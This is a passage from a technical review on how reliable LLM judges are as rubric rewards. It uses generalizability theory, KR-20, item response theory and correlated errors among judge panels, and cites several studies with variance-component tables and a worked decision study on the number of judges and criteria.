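Messing's items combine differences between questions with differences between answers. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) separated the two by collecting several answers from each model to the same question. Five models answered the 80 two-turn questions of MT-Bench, a general conversation benchmark, ten times each. The same five models each scored every answer from 1 to 10, producing 4,000 scores per model.

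| Model that wrote the answers | Question | Answer to the same question | Judge severity | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.530 | 0.266 | 0.947 | 1.486 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.882 | 0.238 | 0.503 | 1.130 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.634 | 0.076 | 0.339 | 0.564 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.435 | 0.661 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.393 | 0.000 | 0.427 | 0.830 |

We calculate from these components that judge severity accounts for 18% to 29% of the variance of a single score. For the benchmark average, with one answer per question and one judge, its share is above 94% for every model. As in Messing's study, this is because averaging over more questions does not reduce the variance from judge severity.

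Zhu and colleagues were interested in benchmark averages, but the column for answers to the same question is the most relevant to GRPO. It measures how much one model's answers to the same question differ in quality, which is the signal in a group. The residual contains run noise and all interactions with the judge. If we treat the residual as the error, the reliability of one judge's scores within a group is 0.15 for Qwen, 0.17 for Llama, 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. These figures are probably too low, because the residual also includes a judge's harshness toward particular questions, which cancels within a group. The experiment cannot separate this part from run noise because each judge scored each answer only once.

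The low signal is still a concern because Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models varied less in the quality of their answers. The signal within a group may therefore shrink as a policy improves.

The results also depend on the benchmark. On MindEval, models act as mental health supporters in simulated ten-turn conversations, and judges scored them from 1 to 5. Differences between scenarios were small, and judge severity was the largest component for four of the five models. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the scenarios vary little in difficulty because they all use the same criteria with different simulated patients.

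To correct for severity, they rotate the judges so that each scores the same number of answers and the differences in severity cancel in the average. This takes no more judge calls than using one judge. They compared rotation with three alternatives at five judge calls per question, and counted how often the top-ranked model differed from the one ranked first on the full data.

| Who scores the answers | Different model in first place |
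|---|---|
| One judge scores five answers per question | 51% |
| A randomly drawn judge scores each of five answers | 33% |
| All five judges score one answer | 27% |
| Five judges take turns over five answers | 20% |

Rotating judges within a GRPO group would bring differences in judge severity back into the rewards. A developer who wants the benefit of several judges while running only one on each response could rotate them between task prompts, so that each group has a single judge.

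The comparison takes the average of the five judges as the correct answer. Rotation can recover that average, but it cannot remove a bias that the judges share. It also cannot remove a judge's preference for particular answers, because the statistical model treats each judge's bias as one constant. For example, Qwen's own scores put it in a tie for first place, although the panel ranked it last.

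### Human and model raters on the same essays

Comparing these amounts of disagreement with those of human raters on the same material would show whether they are unusual. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) compared two trained human raters with seven language models. Thirty college students each wrote two stories and two email replies in Chinese, using tasks from the Advanced Placement exam. All nine raters scored all 120 texts from 0 to 6 using the official guidelines, with the student as the object of measurement.

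| Component | Story, human | Story, model | Email, human | Email, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | .286 | .345 | .504 | .345 |
| Task | .090 | .037 | .103 | .000 |
| Rater severity | .091 | .036 | .096 | .000 |
| Student-by-task | .093 | .130 | .297 | .433 |
| Student-by-rater | .059 | .094 | .054 | .021 |
| Task-by-rater | .000 | .070 | .004 | .188 |
| Residual | .068 | .311 | .088 | .396 |

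The models disagreed about individual texts much more than the two human raters did, with a residual more than four times as large. But the models were closer to each other in overall severity, so comparing only average scores would have made them look more consistent. With two tasks of each type and two raters, the generalizability coefficient was .81 for human raters and .71 for models.

One coefficient in the study is close to the measure needed for a rubric reward. It describes how reliably one rater ranks texts written for the same task, counting differences between those texts as signal. For human raters it was .75 on stories and .85 on emails, and for models it was .54 and .65. The models' coefficients fell to .39 and .29 when Song and colleagues instead measured how well one text predicts a student's performance on other tasks.

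Combining human and model raters helped in some cases. One person and two models gave more reliable scores than three models. On the email tasks, however, one person and one model were more reliable than one person and two models. The study weighted all raters equally, so the extra model raised the models' share of the score from half to two thirds. Adding a rater can therefore reduce reliability if it takes weight from a better one.

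The sample is small, and two human raters provide only a rough estimate of how much people differ in severity. The models range from ChatGPT-3.5 to ChatGPT o1, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the comparison provides little evidence about current judges. Each model scored each text only once, so the large residual mixes stable disagreement between the models with random variation between runs.

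### How often a judge contradicts itself

Studies with repeated runs report very different amounts of noise. Haldar and Hockenmaier's *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that judges were often inconsistent with themselves when rating summaries. Messing cites an agreement coefficient from that paper as low as 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges at a temperature of 1 were consistent with themselves 86% of the time, while different judges agreed 76% of the time. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found much less noise. It had a rubric judge score ten fixed solutions ten times each, and the judge's verdicts on the criteria agreed at a rate of 0.983.

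The tasks probably explain part of this range. It is easier to judge whether a solution contains a particular step than how coherent a summary is. The measures also differ. If the rate of 0.983 refers to pairs of runs, then two runs disagree on 1.7% of verdicts, and the variance of the run noise is half of that, or 0.0085 per verdict. This is small in absolute terms, but whether it is small compared with the signal depends on how much the responses differ, which an agreement rate does not measure. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), twelve judges each scored the same response ten times. Most scores were near the top of the scale, and preferred responses scored only slightly higher than rejected ones, so even small inconsistencies could change which response scored higher.

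An average score can stay stable despite this noise. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) repeated the judging of Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a model's answers are judged against those of a reference model. An unchanged rerun moved the overall score by about one point but changed the outcome on 21.2% of the prompts. Telling the judge to prioritize accuracy changed the outcome on a further 6.7% of prompts, with little effect on the overall score. Such changes largely cancel in a benchmark score, but in training each would alter the reward of a particular response.

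### Judges that repeat themselves exactly

Setting the temperature to zero can eliminate much of the run noise, but it does not make the scores reliable. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a judge that gave identical scores in two runs. This gave it a reliability coefficient of 1.000, which it would have received however bad its judgments were.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, measured the variation in scores that remains when repeated runs agree. They collected 60 travel plans for groups of two, three, five or eight people with conflicting wishes. They rewrote each plan 55 times, keeping the same itinerary, prices and compromises. In some versions they discussed the travelers in a different order, in some they moved a piece of evidence, and in others they changed only the headings or the formatting. Three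 judges scored each version once from 1 to 10 at a temperature of zero, and scored the original five times. Zheng and colleagues treat all differences between the versions' scores as error because the content was the same.

For plans of medium quality for eight travelers, the variances were:

| Judge | Exact repeats | Rewritten versions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.00 | 1.67 |
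| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.31 | 1.32 |

Gemini gave exactly the same score every time it saw the same text, but its scores varied most between versions, with a variance of 1.67 (a standard deviation of 1.3 points). In one case, discussing the same three travelers in a different order raised Gemini's score from 3.5 to 5.5. Scoring the same text repeatedly and averaging the results would not have revealed or reduced this variation.

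DeepSeek shows the opposite pattern. Its scores varied even at a temperature of zero, and each version was scored in a single run, so its variance of 1.32 between versions includes the run noise. Subtracting the variance between exact repeats, 1.31, leaves only 0.01. The ratio between the two columns therefore can't be compared across judges without looking at the variances themselves.

Scores varied most when versions of the plan presented the travelers differently. With eight travelers, the variance over all three judges was 0.93 when the versions reversed cause and effect in explaining a compromise, 0.85 when they changed the order of the travelers, and 0.52 when they changed only low-level formatting. Exact repeats gave 0.34. In training, the policy could learn to use whatever order a judge consistently prefers, which would turn the variation from ordering into a systematic reward error.

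The wording of the judge's instructions can have the same hidden effect. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose the better answer in each of 40 pairs. They crossed 48 wordings with both orders of the answers and four runs. When they lowered the temperature of Qwen3.6-27B from 1 to 0, the component for run noise fell from 0.354 to 0.006, but the component for wording rose nearly fivefold, from 0.011 to 0.054. Further tests on 320 new pairs and 24 new wordings confirmed the increase.

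To see how this happens in a simplified case, suppose a judge chooses answer A with a probability of 60% under one wording and 40% under another. At a temperature of 1, the total disagreement is 0.50 in the measure that Feng and colleagues use. The wording accounts for 0.02 of it, and chance accounts for the rest. At a temperature of zero, the judge always picks its more probable verdict, so it chooses A every time under one wording and B every time under the other. The total disagreement is still 0.50, but the wording now accounts for all of it.

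Their study also shows how easily researchers can miss the change. A simple method compares how often each wording leads to each verdict, but with only four runs, these frequencies will differ by chance even if the wording has no effect. This method gave 0.0546 for the wording component at both temperatures. We calculate from the published formula that run noise accounted for 0.043 of the estimate at temperature 1. Feng and colleagues remove this noise by counting agreement only between different runs, which is equivalent to subtracting the residual mean square in an analysis of variance. To check the correction, they gave the judge identical instructions under different labels. With two runs, the simple method still produced a wording component of 0.041, while the corrected estimate was close to zero.

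### Fixed weights and weights chosen by the judge

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether more structured scoring makes the judge less sensitive to presentation. They used Gemini at a temperature of zero, which eliminated run noise, and left out the low-quality plans.

| Scoring method | Variance, two travelers | Variance, eight travelers |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.45 | 1.57 |
| Five graded dimensions with fixed weights | 0.70 | 0.82 |
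| Yes-or-no checklist with fixed weights | 1.10 | 2.22 |
| A score for each traveler, judge chooses weights | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| The same scores for each traveler, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The checklist, which works like a rubric reward stretched to a scale from 1 to 10, had the largest variance, at 2.22. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, that is a standard deviation of 0.17 between versions of the same plan. Breaking a judgment into yes-or-no questions therefore does not guarantee a stable reward. One likely reason is that a small change in a borderline judgment can flip a whole verdict, while on a graded scale it might move the score by one point.

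However, the table contains only the error, so it doesn't show that the checklist is the worst reward. A method that gives every plan nearly the same score would have a very small error. Calculating reliability also requires knowing how far each method separates good plans from mediocre ones.

The last two rows use the same scores for the individual travelers and differ only in the weights. With eight travelers, letting the judge choose the weights raised the variance by a third, from 0.72 to 0.96. Unequal weights average out less noise even when they are fixed, but this explains only a small part of the increase. Fixed unequal weights, calculated from the travelers' requests before any plan was scored, gave a variance between 0.73 and 0.78.

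In one plan for five people, Gemini moved weight from travelers it judged satisfied to those it judged poorly served. This lowered the total score by 0.69 points compared with the average weights for the same plan. Such shifts matter most when satisfaction differs widely between travelers, and would have no effect if everyone were equally satisfied.

With eight travelers, the average shift due to changing weights was 14% of the standard deviation of the final score, and one in twenty shifts exceeded 38%. Zheng and colleagues compare these shifts with the reward differences that GRPO uses, and derive how often an advantage would have the wrong sign. But the standard deviation measures variation among versions of a single plan, not among competing plans of different quality, so we can't infer from the percentages alone how often the ranking in a real group would change.

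### Why percentages do not carry over

A component's share of the variance depends on the total, so it changes when any other component changes. In the study by Song and colleagues, the models' residual of .311 made up 30% of the variance for stories. If the students had been half as far apart in overall ability, the student component would have been .086 instead of .345. The residual would then have made up 41% of the variance, and the reliability of one model's ranking of the stories would have fallen from .54 to .35, even though the models were just as noisy as before. Rollouts from one policy are likely to resemble each other more than texts by 30 students do, so percentages from the essay study would understate the relative importance of noise in training.

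The form of the question also affects where scores vary. Messing had the same three judges assess the political ideology of AI-written texts in two ways, with 54,000 calls for each. When the judges rated each text from 1 to 5, differences between items within a category made up 72.4% of the variance and the item-by-judge interaction 12.8%. When they chose between two texts, these shares were 13.1% and 29.7%. Using only one judge would have increased the error variance of the average by 23% with ratings and by 101% with comparisons. Part of the difference came from a tendency to choose the second text, which Claude Haiku did 92% of the time in the pilot study.

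For yes-or-no verdicts, the proportion of "yes" also limits the variance, as described above. Even within Messing's safety benchmark, the residual variance ranged from 0.001 for answers that gave specialized advice to 0.033 for those about sex crimes. A developer who used the average over all categories would greatly overestimate the noise in some and underestimate it in others.

Variance components in their original units carry over to other studies better than percentages do, as long as the judge, the scoring scale and the kind of response stay the same. The results on wording show why the conditions need to match as well. Messing found small effects for paraphrases of one instruction, and *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which crossed models with three common prompting strategies, also describes the variance due to prompts as small. In Feng and colleagues' study, the size of the wording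 component depended on the temperature. These results don't justify leaving wording out of a study of a new rubric.

### Which facets the studies crossed

A short search found no study that crosses judge, criterion, instruction wording and occasion on rollouts from a policy in training, though several come close. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 grade 52 submissions against rubrics four times each, but with only one set of grading instructions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared several judges that checked criteria either one at a time or all together, and repeated a tenth of the all-together judgments. Anand's 350,000 judgments include repeated runs by several judges, but they compare whole systems.

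Studies of training have other gaps. Liu and colleagues changed the judge between training runs, so they compared the finished policies. *Autorubric* (2026) used two judges to assess a policy before and during training, but the second judge scored newly sampled responses. A difference between the two sets of scores could therefore come from the judges or the responses.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The study sketched earlier for the fever rubric would need 2,400 verdicts, far fewer than the roughly 50,000 used in Messing's safety experiment. A developer could save rollouts from a few points in training and rescore them under different conditions without training anything new.

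| Study | Object of measurement | Judge | Criteria | Instruction wording | Repeated runs | Other conditions varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messing, safety | Answer with its test prompt | Varied | Fixed | Varied | Yes | Temperature |
| Zhu and colleagues | Model | Varied | Fixed | Fixed | No | Question, answer |
| Song and colleagues | Student | Varied | Varied, analyzed separately | Fixed for each task | No | Writing task |
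| Zheng and colleagues | Travel plan | Varied | Varied between scoring methods | Fixed for each method | Yes | Presentation of the plan |
| Feng and colleagues | Pair of answers | Varied | Fixed | Varied | Yes | Order of answers, temperature |
| *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* | Solution | Fixed | Varied | Fixed | Yes | None |
| *Into the Unknown* | Submission | Varied | Varied | Fixed | Yes | None |
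| *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* | Response | Varied | Varied | Fixed | For a tenth | Criteria judged singly or together |
| *Autorubric* | Policy before and during training | Varied, but on different responses | Varied | Fixed | No | Training step |

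## What reliability coefficients say when checked against known answers

The crossed experiments mostly compare judges with one another or with themselves, so they measure reliability (how far a score would stay the same under other conditions) but not validity (whether the score reflects the quality it is meant to measure). A few researchers have calculated reliability coefficients on material with known correct verdicts, or have compared a judge's overall verdict with its own scores on the criteria. Their results show that a coefficient often depends more on the responses and the criteria than on the judge.

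### The same coefficient for a judge and for a perfect scorer

For *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Louis Zhu assembled 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question has a checklist of ten elements, and each answer contains a random selection of them, word for word. A distractor, which is a sentence on the same subtopic that makes a different claim, often replaces a missing element. The way the answers were assembled therefore determines the correct verdicts, called gold verdicts.

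Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the answers and returned usable output for 180 of them. Of its 1,800 verdicts, 85 (4.72%) were wrong. It marked 0.1% of the present elements as missing and 10.4% of the missing elements as present. For example, it credited an answer about refrigerators with describing an expansion valve when the answer mentioned expansion but no valve.

Louis Zhu then calculated KR-20 (Kuder-Richardson formula 20), which measures internal consistency, or how far the criteria on a checklist agree about which responses are better:

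KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²)

Here K is the number of criteria, pⱼ is the share of responses that meet criterion j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. If the criteria are unrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the criteria's variances, and KR-20 is zero. KR-20 rises when responses that meet one criterion tend to meet the others, because the totals then vary more. In the gold verdicts, about 55% of responses meet each of the ten criteria, so the criteria's variances sum to about 2.47, while the variance of the totals is 4.67. KR-20 is therefore 10/9 × (1 − 2.47/4.67) = 0.52. Cronbach's alpha extends the same formula to graded scores. In the variance model, both coefficients are the Eρ² of a design with one judge, one run and randomly sampled criteria.

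KR-20 was 0.5223 on Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 on the gold verdicts. A developer who read 0.52 as the judge's reliability would therefore rate a scorer that makes no mistakes about the same. In any design with a single judge, the judge's errors are mixed with real differences between answers and elements.

The close match is partly a coincidence. If Haiku had made errors at the same rates but independently of one another, KR-20 would have averaged 0.470. But its errors were clustered, with 46 of the 85 in three questions. When a judge wrongly accepts several elements of the same answer, that answer's total rises, which can raise KR-20 just as a real difference in quality would.

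This small demonstration used one judge, and only 13 questions had usable output. The 95% interval for the difference between the two coefficients runs from −0.07 to 0.07. Recognizing sentences that appear word for word is also easier than applying most rubrics. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact error rate, because the formula has no term for the judge.

### Range restriction

Louis Zhu simulated banks of 210 responses, varying how much the responses in each bank differed in quality, to see what else affects KR-20. Every response in the narrowest bank had a 50% chance of containing each element, while in the widest bank that chance ranged from 10% to 90% across responses.

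| Chance of containing an element | No errors | 4.72% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors | 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every response | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 40% to 60% | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| 30% to 70% | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 20% to 80% | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 10% to 90% | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.27 |

At Haiku's error rate, KR-20 ranges from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on the bank. A judge with a 10% error rate and a judge with a 20% error rate can get almost the same KR-20, 0.45 and 0.46, if the second judge scores more varied responses.

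This effect, called range restriction, also lowered the reliability in the essay example when the students were closer in ability. The scorer was as accurate as before, but its errors were larger relative to the differences between students.

A low Eρ² on a group of similar rollouts indicates that much of the ranking in that group is noise. It doesn't show that the judge is poor, because range restriction lowers Eρ² even when the judge's errors stay the same size. Developers should therefore measure a reward's reliability on rollouts from the policy, and compare judges by having them score the same responses.

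Louis Zhu recommends calculating every coefficient on the gold verdicts too. The gold value is what a perfect scorer would get on the same bank, so it shows how much of the gap below 1 is not due to the judge. Matching the gold value doesn't prove that the judge is accurate, as Haiku's results show. The rates of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected elements measure the judge's errors directly, and they are more useful when broken down by criterion. Five of the 130 checklist lines in the study accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so this breakdown would show a developer which lines to rewrite.

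### Good rubrics with low internal consistency

KR-20 treats it as error when a response meets one criterion and misses another. This makes sense for a vocabulary test, where every word is supposed to measure the same ability. But a rubric often lists requirements that have little to do with each other. Saying that fever medicine should be dosed by weight, for example, does not make a response more likely to suggest writing down temperatures.

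For the four rollouts in the fever example, KR-20 is −1.0. The criteria's variances add up to 0.875, but the variance of the totals is only 0.5, because the one rollout that suggests writing down temperatures misses two of the other criteria. Four rollouts are far too few for a serious estimate, and this result doesn't make the rubric a bad one. A developer could raise KR-20 by replacing the criteria with four ways of asking about warning signs, but the more consistent reward would no longer cover dosing and aspirin.

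Low internal consistency, as measured by KR-20, is a problem if the criteria are random, because another draft of the rubric might then rank the responses differently. If the criteria are fixed, a perfect scorer has a reliability of 1 whatever KR-20 is.

### Coefficients for pass marks

The same choice affects coefficients for pass-or-fail decisions, for example when a developer keeps only responses that meet at least five of ten criteria. Generalizability theory has a version of Φ for a pass mark λ:

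Φ(λ) = (σ²(r) + (μ − λ)²) / (σ²(r) + (μ − λ)² + σ²(Δ))

This coefficient compares the squared distances of the universe scores from the pass mark with the same distances plus the absolute error. Because it lies between 0 and 1 and refers to a pass mark, it is easy to mistake for the probability of a correct decision. Livingston-Lewis accuracy does estimate a probability, namely how often a response's result would match the one it would get on the larger domain of criteria from which the ten in use are sampled. Louis Zhu calculated both statistics for Haiku and for the gold verdicts.

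| Elements needed to pass | Haiku's correct decisions | Φ(λ), Haiku | Φ(λ), gold | Livingston-Lewis, Haiku | Livingston-Lewis, gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The gold verdicts are always correct, yet they score only 0.54 to 0.68 on Φ(λ) and 0.75 to 0.85 on Livingston-Lewis accuracy, because both statistics count the choice of ten elements as a source of error. These statistics help predict whether a pass would hold on a different checklist, but measuring how often the judge's decision is right on this checklist requires gold verdicts.

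### Overall verdicts that the criteria do not explain

Researchers can test a judge without gold labels by checking whether its verdicts follow from its own rubric. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, using Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. In a single reply, the judge compares two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gives an overall verdict. If the overall verdict follows from the five criteria, a regression on their scores should predict it well.

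For GPT-4o mini, the regression left 26% of the variance in overall verdicts unexplained. The figure was 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 52% for QwQ-32B with reasoning on, and between 87% and 91% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning off. Allowing for curved relationships and interactions between criteria made little difference.

Feuer and colleagues interpret the unexplained variance as a failure to follow the rubric, but they also instruct the judge to decide how much each criterion matters for each task. Their regression can't capture those differences because it uses one set of weights for all tasks. Suppose a judge counts only correctness for half of the tasks and only style for the other half, and the two criteria are unrelated. The regression would explain only half of the variance, even though the judge followed its instructions. Some of DeepSeek's unexplained variance may also come from replies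 that the software could not read and counted as ties, which made up 13% to 17% of its scores in these settings. The percentages are therefore upper bounds on how far these judges, all of them now old, departed from the rubric.

The problem mainly affects implicit aggregation, where the judge gives a single rating for the whole rubric. When software adds up the verdicts on each criterion with fixed weights, as in the fever example, those verdicts determine the reward by definition.

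Adding up the verdicts doesn't help, however, if the judge fails to tell the criteria apart. Averaged over the four judges, the rank correlations between most pairs of criteria were above 0.93, so the five criteria provided little more information than one would. A judge may form a general impression and repeat it for each criterion, or a model that writes more correct answers may also write more complete ones. These explanations can't be separated without gold labels. In Louis Zhu's bank, the average correlation between elements was 0.098 in both the gold verdicts and Haiku's, so Haiku added no general impression of its own.

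Cronbach's alpha did not reveal this. It was about 0.90 or higher for correctness, completeness and style because Feuer and colleagues calculated it separately for each criterion, with the benchmark's questions as the items. Alpha also rises with the number of items. We calculate that with 500 questions, an average correlation of only 0.02 between them gives an alpha of 0.91.

### Consistent and wrong

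Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, vary the judge's instructions, which brings them closer to measuring the judge itself. Item response theory is a family of models that explain a test answer by the student's ability and the properties of the question. In their version, the quality of a response takes the place of ability, and each wording of the instructions takes the place of a question. The probability that wording p gives response j a score of at least k is:

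P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αₚ(θⱼ − βₚₖ)))

The quality θⱼ is the same under all wordings. The threshold βₚₖ is the quality at which a score of k or more becomes more likely than not, and αₚ measures how sharply the wording separates good responses from bad ones. The study compared the original instructions with three variants that had typing errors, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. Marginal reliability, calculated from the fitted model, is the variance of the estimated qualities divided by the sum of that variance and the average uncertainty of the estimates. The study sets a minimum of 0.7 and treats a lower value as a sign that the AI model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge".

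Louis Zhu objects that this reliability also depends on how much the responses differ, so a capable judge can fall below 0.7 on a set of similar responses. Ratings by Choi and colleagues also cast doubt on a fixed threshold. When they replaced a three-point scale with a five-point scale for three qualities of dialogue replies, reliability rose from 0.57–0.87 to 0.90–0.95. The same seven judges used both scales, so the lower values did not show that the judges lacked capability. Comparing judges on the same responses and the same scale avoids both problems.

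Passing the threshold is also weak evidence of accuracy. When judges rated AI-generated images, their reliability was 0.80 to 0.96, but their scores correlated with human ratings at −0.25 to 0.22. When they rated whether dialogue replies were understandable, their reliability was only 0.34 to 0.53, yet the correlations with human ratings were higher, at 0.25 to 0.38. Noise in the human ratings may explain some of the weak correlations on images. Choi and colleagues suggest that the judges assess different aspects of an image than people do.

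Louis Zhu proposes instead scoring every response under each of several paraphrases of the instructions and reporting the variance component for wording. This works even for a judge whose scores never change on repeat runs, but it requires more than a few paraphrases. In 200 simulated studies with three paraphrases each, the component averaged 0.177 with a standard deviation of 0.183, so a single study could easily miss it or estimate it at double its size.

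A judge can be perfectly stable by giving every response the same score. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) therefore measures stability separately from responsiveness, which is whether the verdict changes when the quality being judged changes. Seven judges averaged 0.945 for stability but 0.319 for responsiveness. Averaging repeated runs can improve stability without affecting responsiveness.

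Sometimes a judge errs because the developer asked it the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a system of several AI agents in which a judge looked for false statements. The judge flagged every statement that conflicted with the facts, even when an agent was only reporting a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges made the same error under the same scoring. Their agreement was not evidence of validity, because they had all been asked the same wrong question.

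### Judges that share a mistake

A reliability study compares judges with one another, so it counts anything they agree on as signal. In the example with four responses and three judges, the variance between responses was 2.44 and the residual variance was 0.67. If 1.00 of that 2.44 came from all three judges preferring long answers, and length had nothing to do with quality, the study would still count the 1.00 as signal.

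| Judges averaged | Eρ² | Share of score variance due to quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| Very many | 1.00 | 0.59 |

With enough judges, the coefficient reaches 1 while 41% of the variance still comes from length.

Gold labels make shared errors measurable. If n judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ̄ between pairs, the variance of their average error shrinks as if there were only this many independent judges:

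n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ̄)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. 100 people had labeled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones. At this correlation, adding more judges could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

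All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. On the 319 pairs where the judges were unanimous, 9.1% of the verdicts were wrong, compared with an expected 0.02%. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best judge was right 84.2% of the time and the majority 77.7%. Ambiguous sentence pairs explain only a small part of the result. On the pairs where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

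Newer models make fewer errors, but they have more of those errors in common. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested judges on 400 pairs of responses in which one response was known to be better.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
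| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The effective number of judges measures how much averaging helps, not how accurate the panel is. The mixed panel has the most independent errors, but the three frontier models are more accurate because they make few errors even before averaging.

Ignoring the correlation also makes comparisons look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues had ten judgments for each pair of responses, made by five models under two sets of instructions. In repeated samples of 100 pairs from one part of the benchmark, a test that treated all 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that treated each pair as one observation.

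Using judges from different companies removes only some of their shared error. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was 0.44 within a model family and 0.39 between families, and the three most similar pairs of judges all came from different families. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to check product data for online shops, found a larger gap, 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, but its 21 judge configurations were still equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes.

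More sophisticated ways of combining the votes have had mixed results. The stable methods that Kohli tested, including one that weighted judges by their known accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the same number of independent judges. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of reward errors by Gupta and Joshi (2026), mentions another study in which a method that models shared errors helped more, but adds that nobody has tested either approach in reinforcement learning.

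The effective numbers also don't carry over directly to a GRPO group, because shared errors cancel there when they affect every rollout equally. To measure the shared errors that remain, a developer needs gold verdicts on several rollouts for the same task prompt. The panel studies instead used sentence pairs, product data and pairs of responses.

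## Decision studies: choosing the number of judges, criteria and repeats

For a rubric reward, a decision study can compare designs with different numbers of judges, criteria and repeated runs. Which of these is best to increase depends on the variance components and on whether the developer treats the criteria as a sample of possible criteria or as the definition of a good answer.

### A worked projection

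The components below are an invented example. They describe a single yes-or-no verdict, coded as 1 or 0, from a judge that checks each criterion in a separate call.

| Component | Variance |
|---|---|
| Response, σ²(r) | 0.020 |
| Response-by-judge, σ²(rj) | 0.005 |
| Response-by-criterion, σ²(rc) | 0.080 |
| Response-by-judge-by-criterion, σ²(rjc) | 0.030 |
| Run noise, σ²(residual) | 0.015 |

With one judge, ten random criteria and one run, the relative error variance is:

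σ²(δ) = 0.005 + 0.080/10 + 0.030/10 + 0.015/10 = 0.0175

Eρ² is therefore 0.020/0.0375 = 0.53. If scores and errors are normally distributed, a reward with this reliability ranks two randomly chosen rollouts in the wrong order 24% of the time. The design needs 10 judge calls per response, and doubling the number of judges, criteria or repeats raises this to 20.

| Design | Calls per response | Eρ², random criteria | Eρ², fixed rubric |
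|---|---|---|---|
| 1 judge, 10 criteria, 1 run | 10 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 2 judges, 10 criteria, 1 run | 20 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| 1 judge, 20 criteria, 1 run | 20 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| 1 judge, 10 criteria, 2 runs | 20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

With random criteria, the largest error term is the 0.008 from the response-by-criterion interaction. It counts as error because the responses would have ranked differently on ten other criteria. Adding a second judge who scores the same ten criteria doesn't change this term, but adding ten more criteria halves it. With a fixed rubric, the 0.008 counts as signal. All the remaining error involves the judge, so a second judge halves it from 0.0095 to 0.00475. Adding criteria to a fixed rubric also changes what the reward measures, so the 0.77 describes a different reward.

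When criteria are random, doubling the judges halves every error term except σ²(rc)/n_c, and doubling the criteria halves every term except σ²(rj)/n_j. Doubling the criteria therefore reduces error more as long as σ²(rc)/n_c is the larger of the two, as it is here (0.008 against 0.005). With 20 criteria, σ²(rc)/n_c falls to 0.004, so doubling the judges next reduces error more. Two judges with 20 criteria give a coefficient of 0.72, compared with 0.71 for one judge with 40 criteria.

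One judge can get only so far. As the number of criteria grows, every term with n_c in its denominator shrinks towards zero, and only the response-by-judge interaction remains:

Eρ² → σ²(r) / (σ²(r) + σ²(rj)) = 0.020 / 0.025 = 0.80

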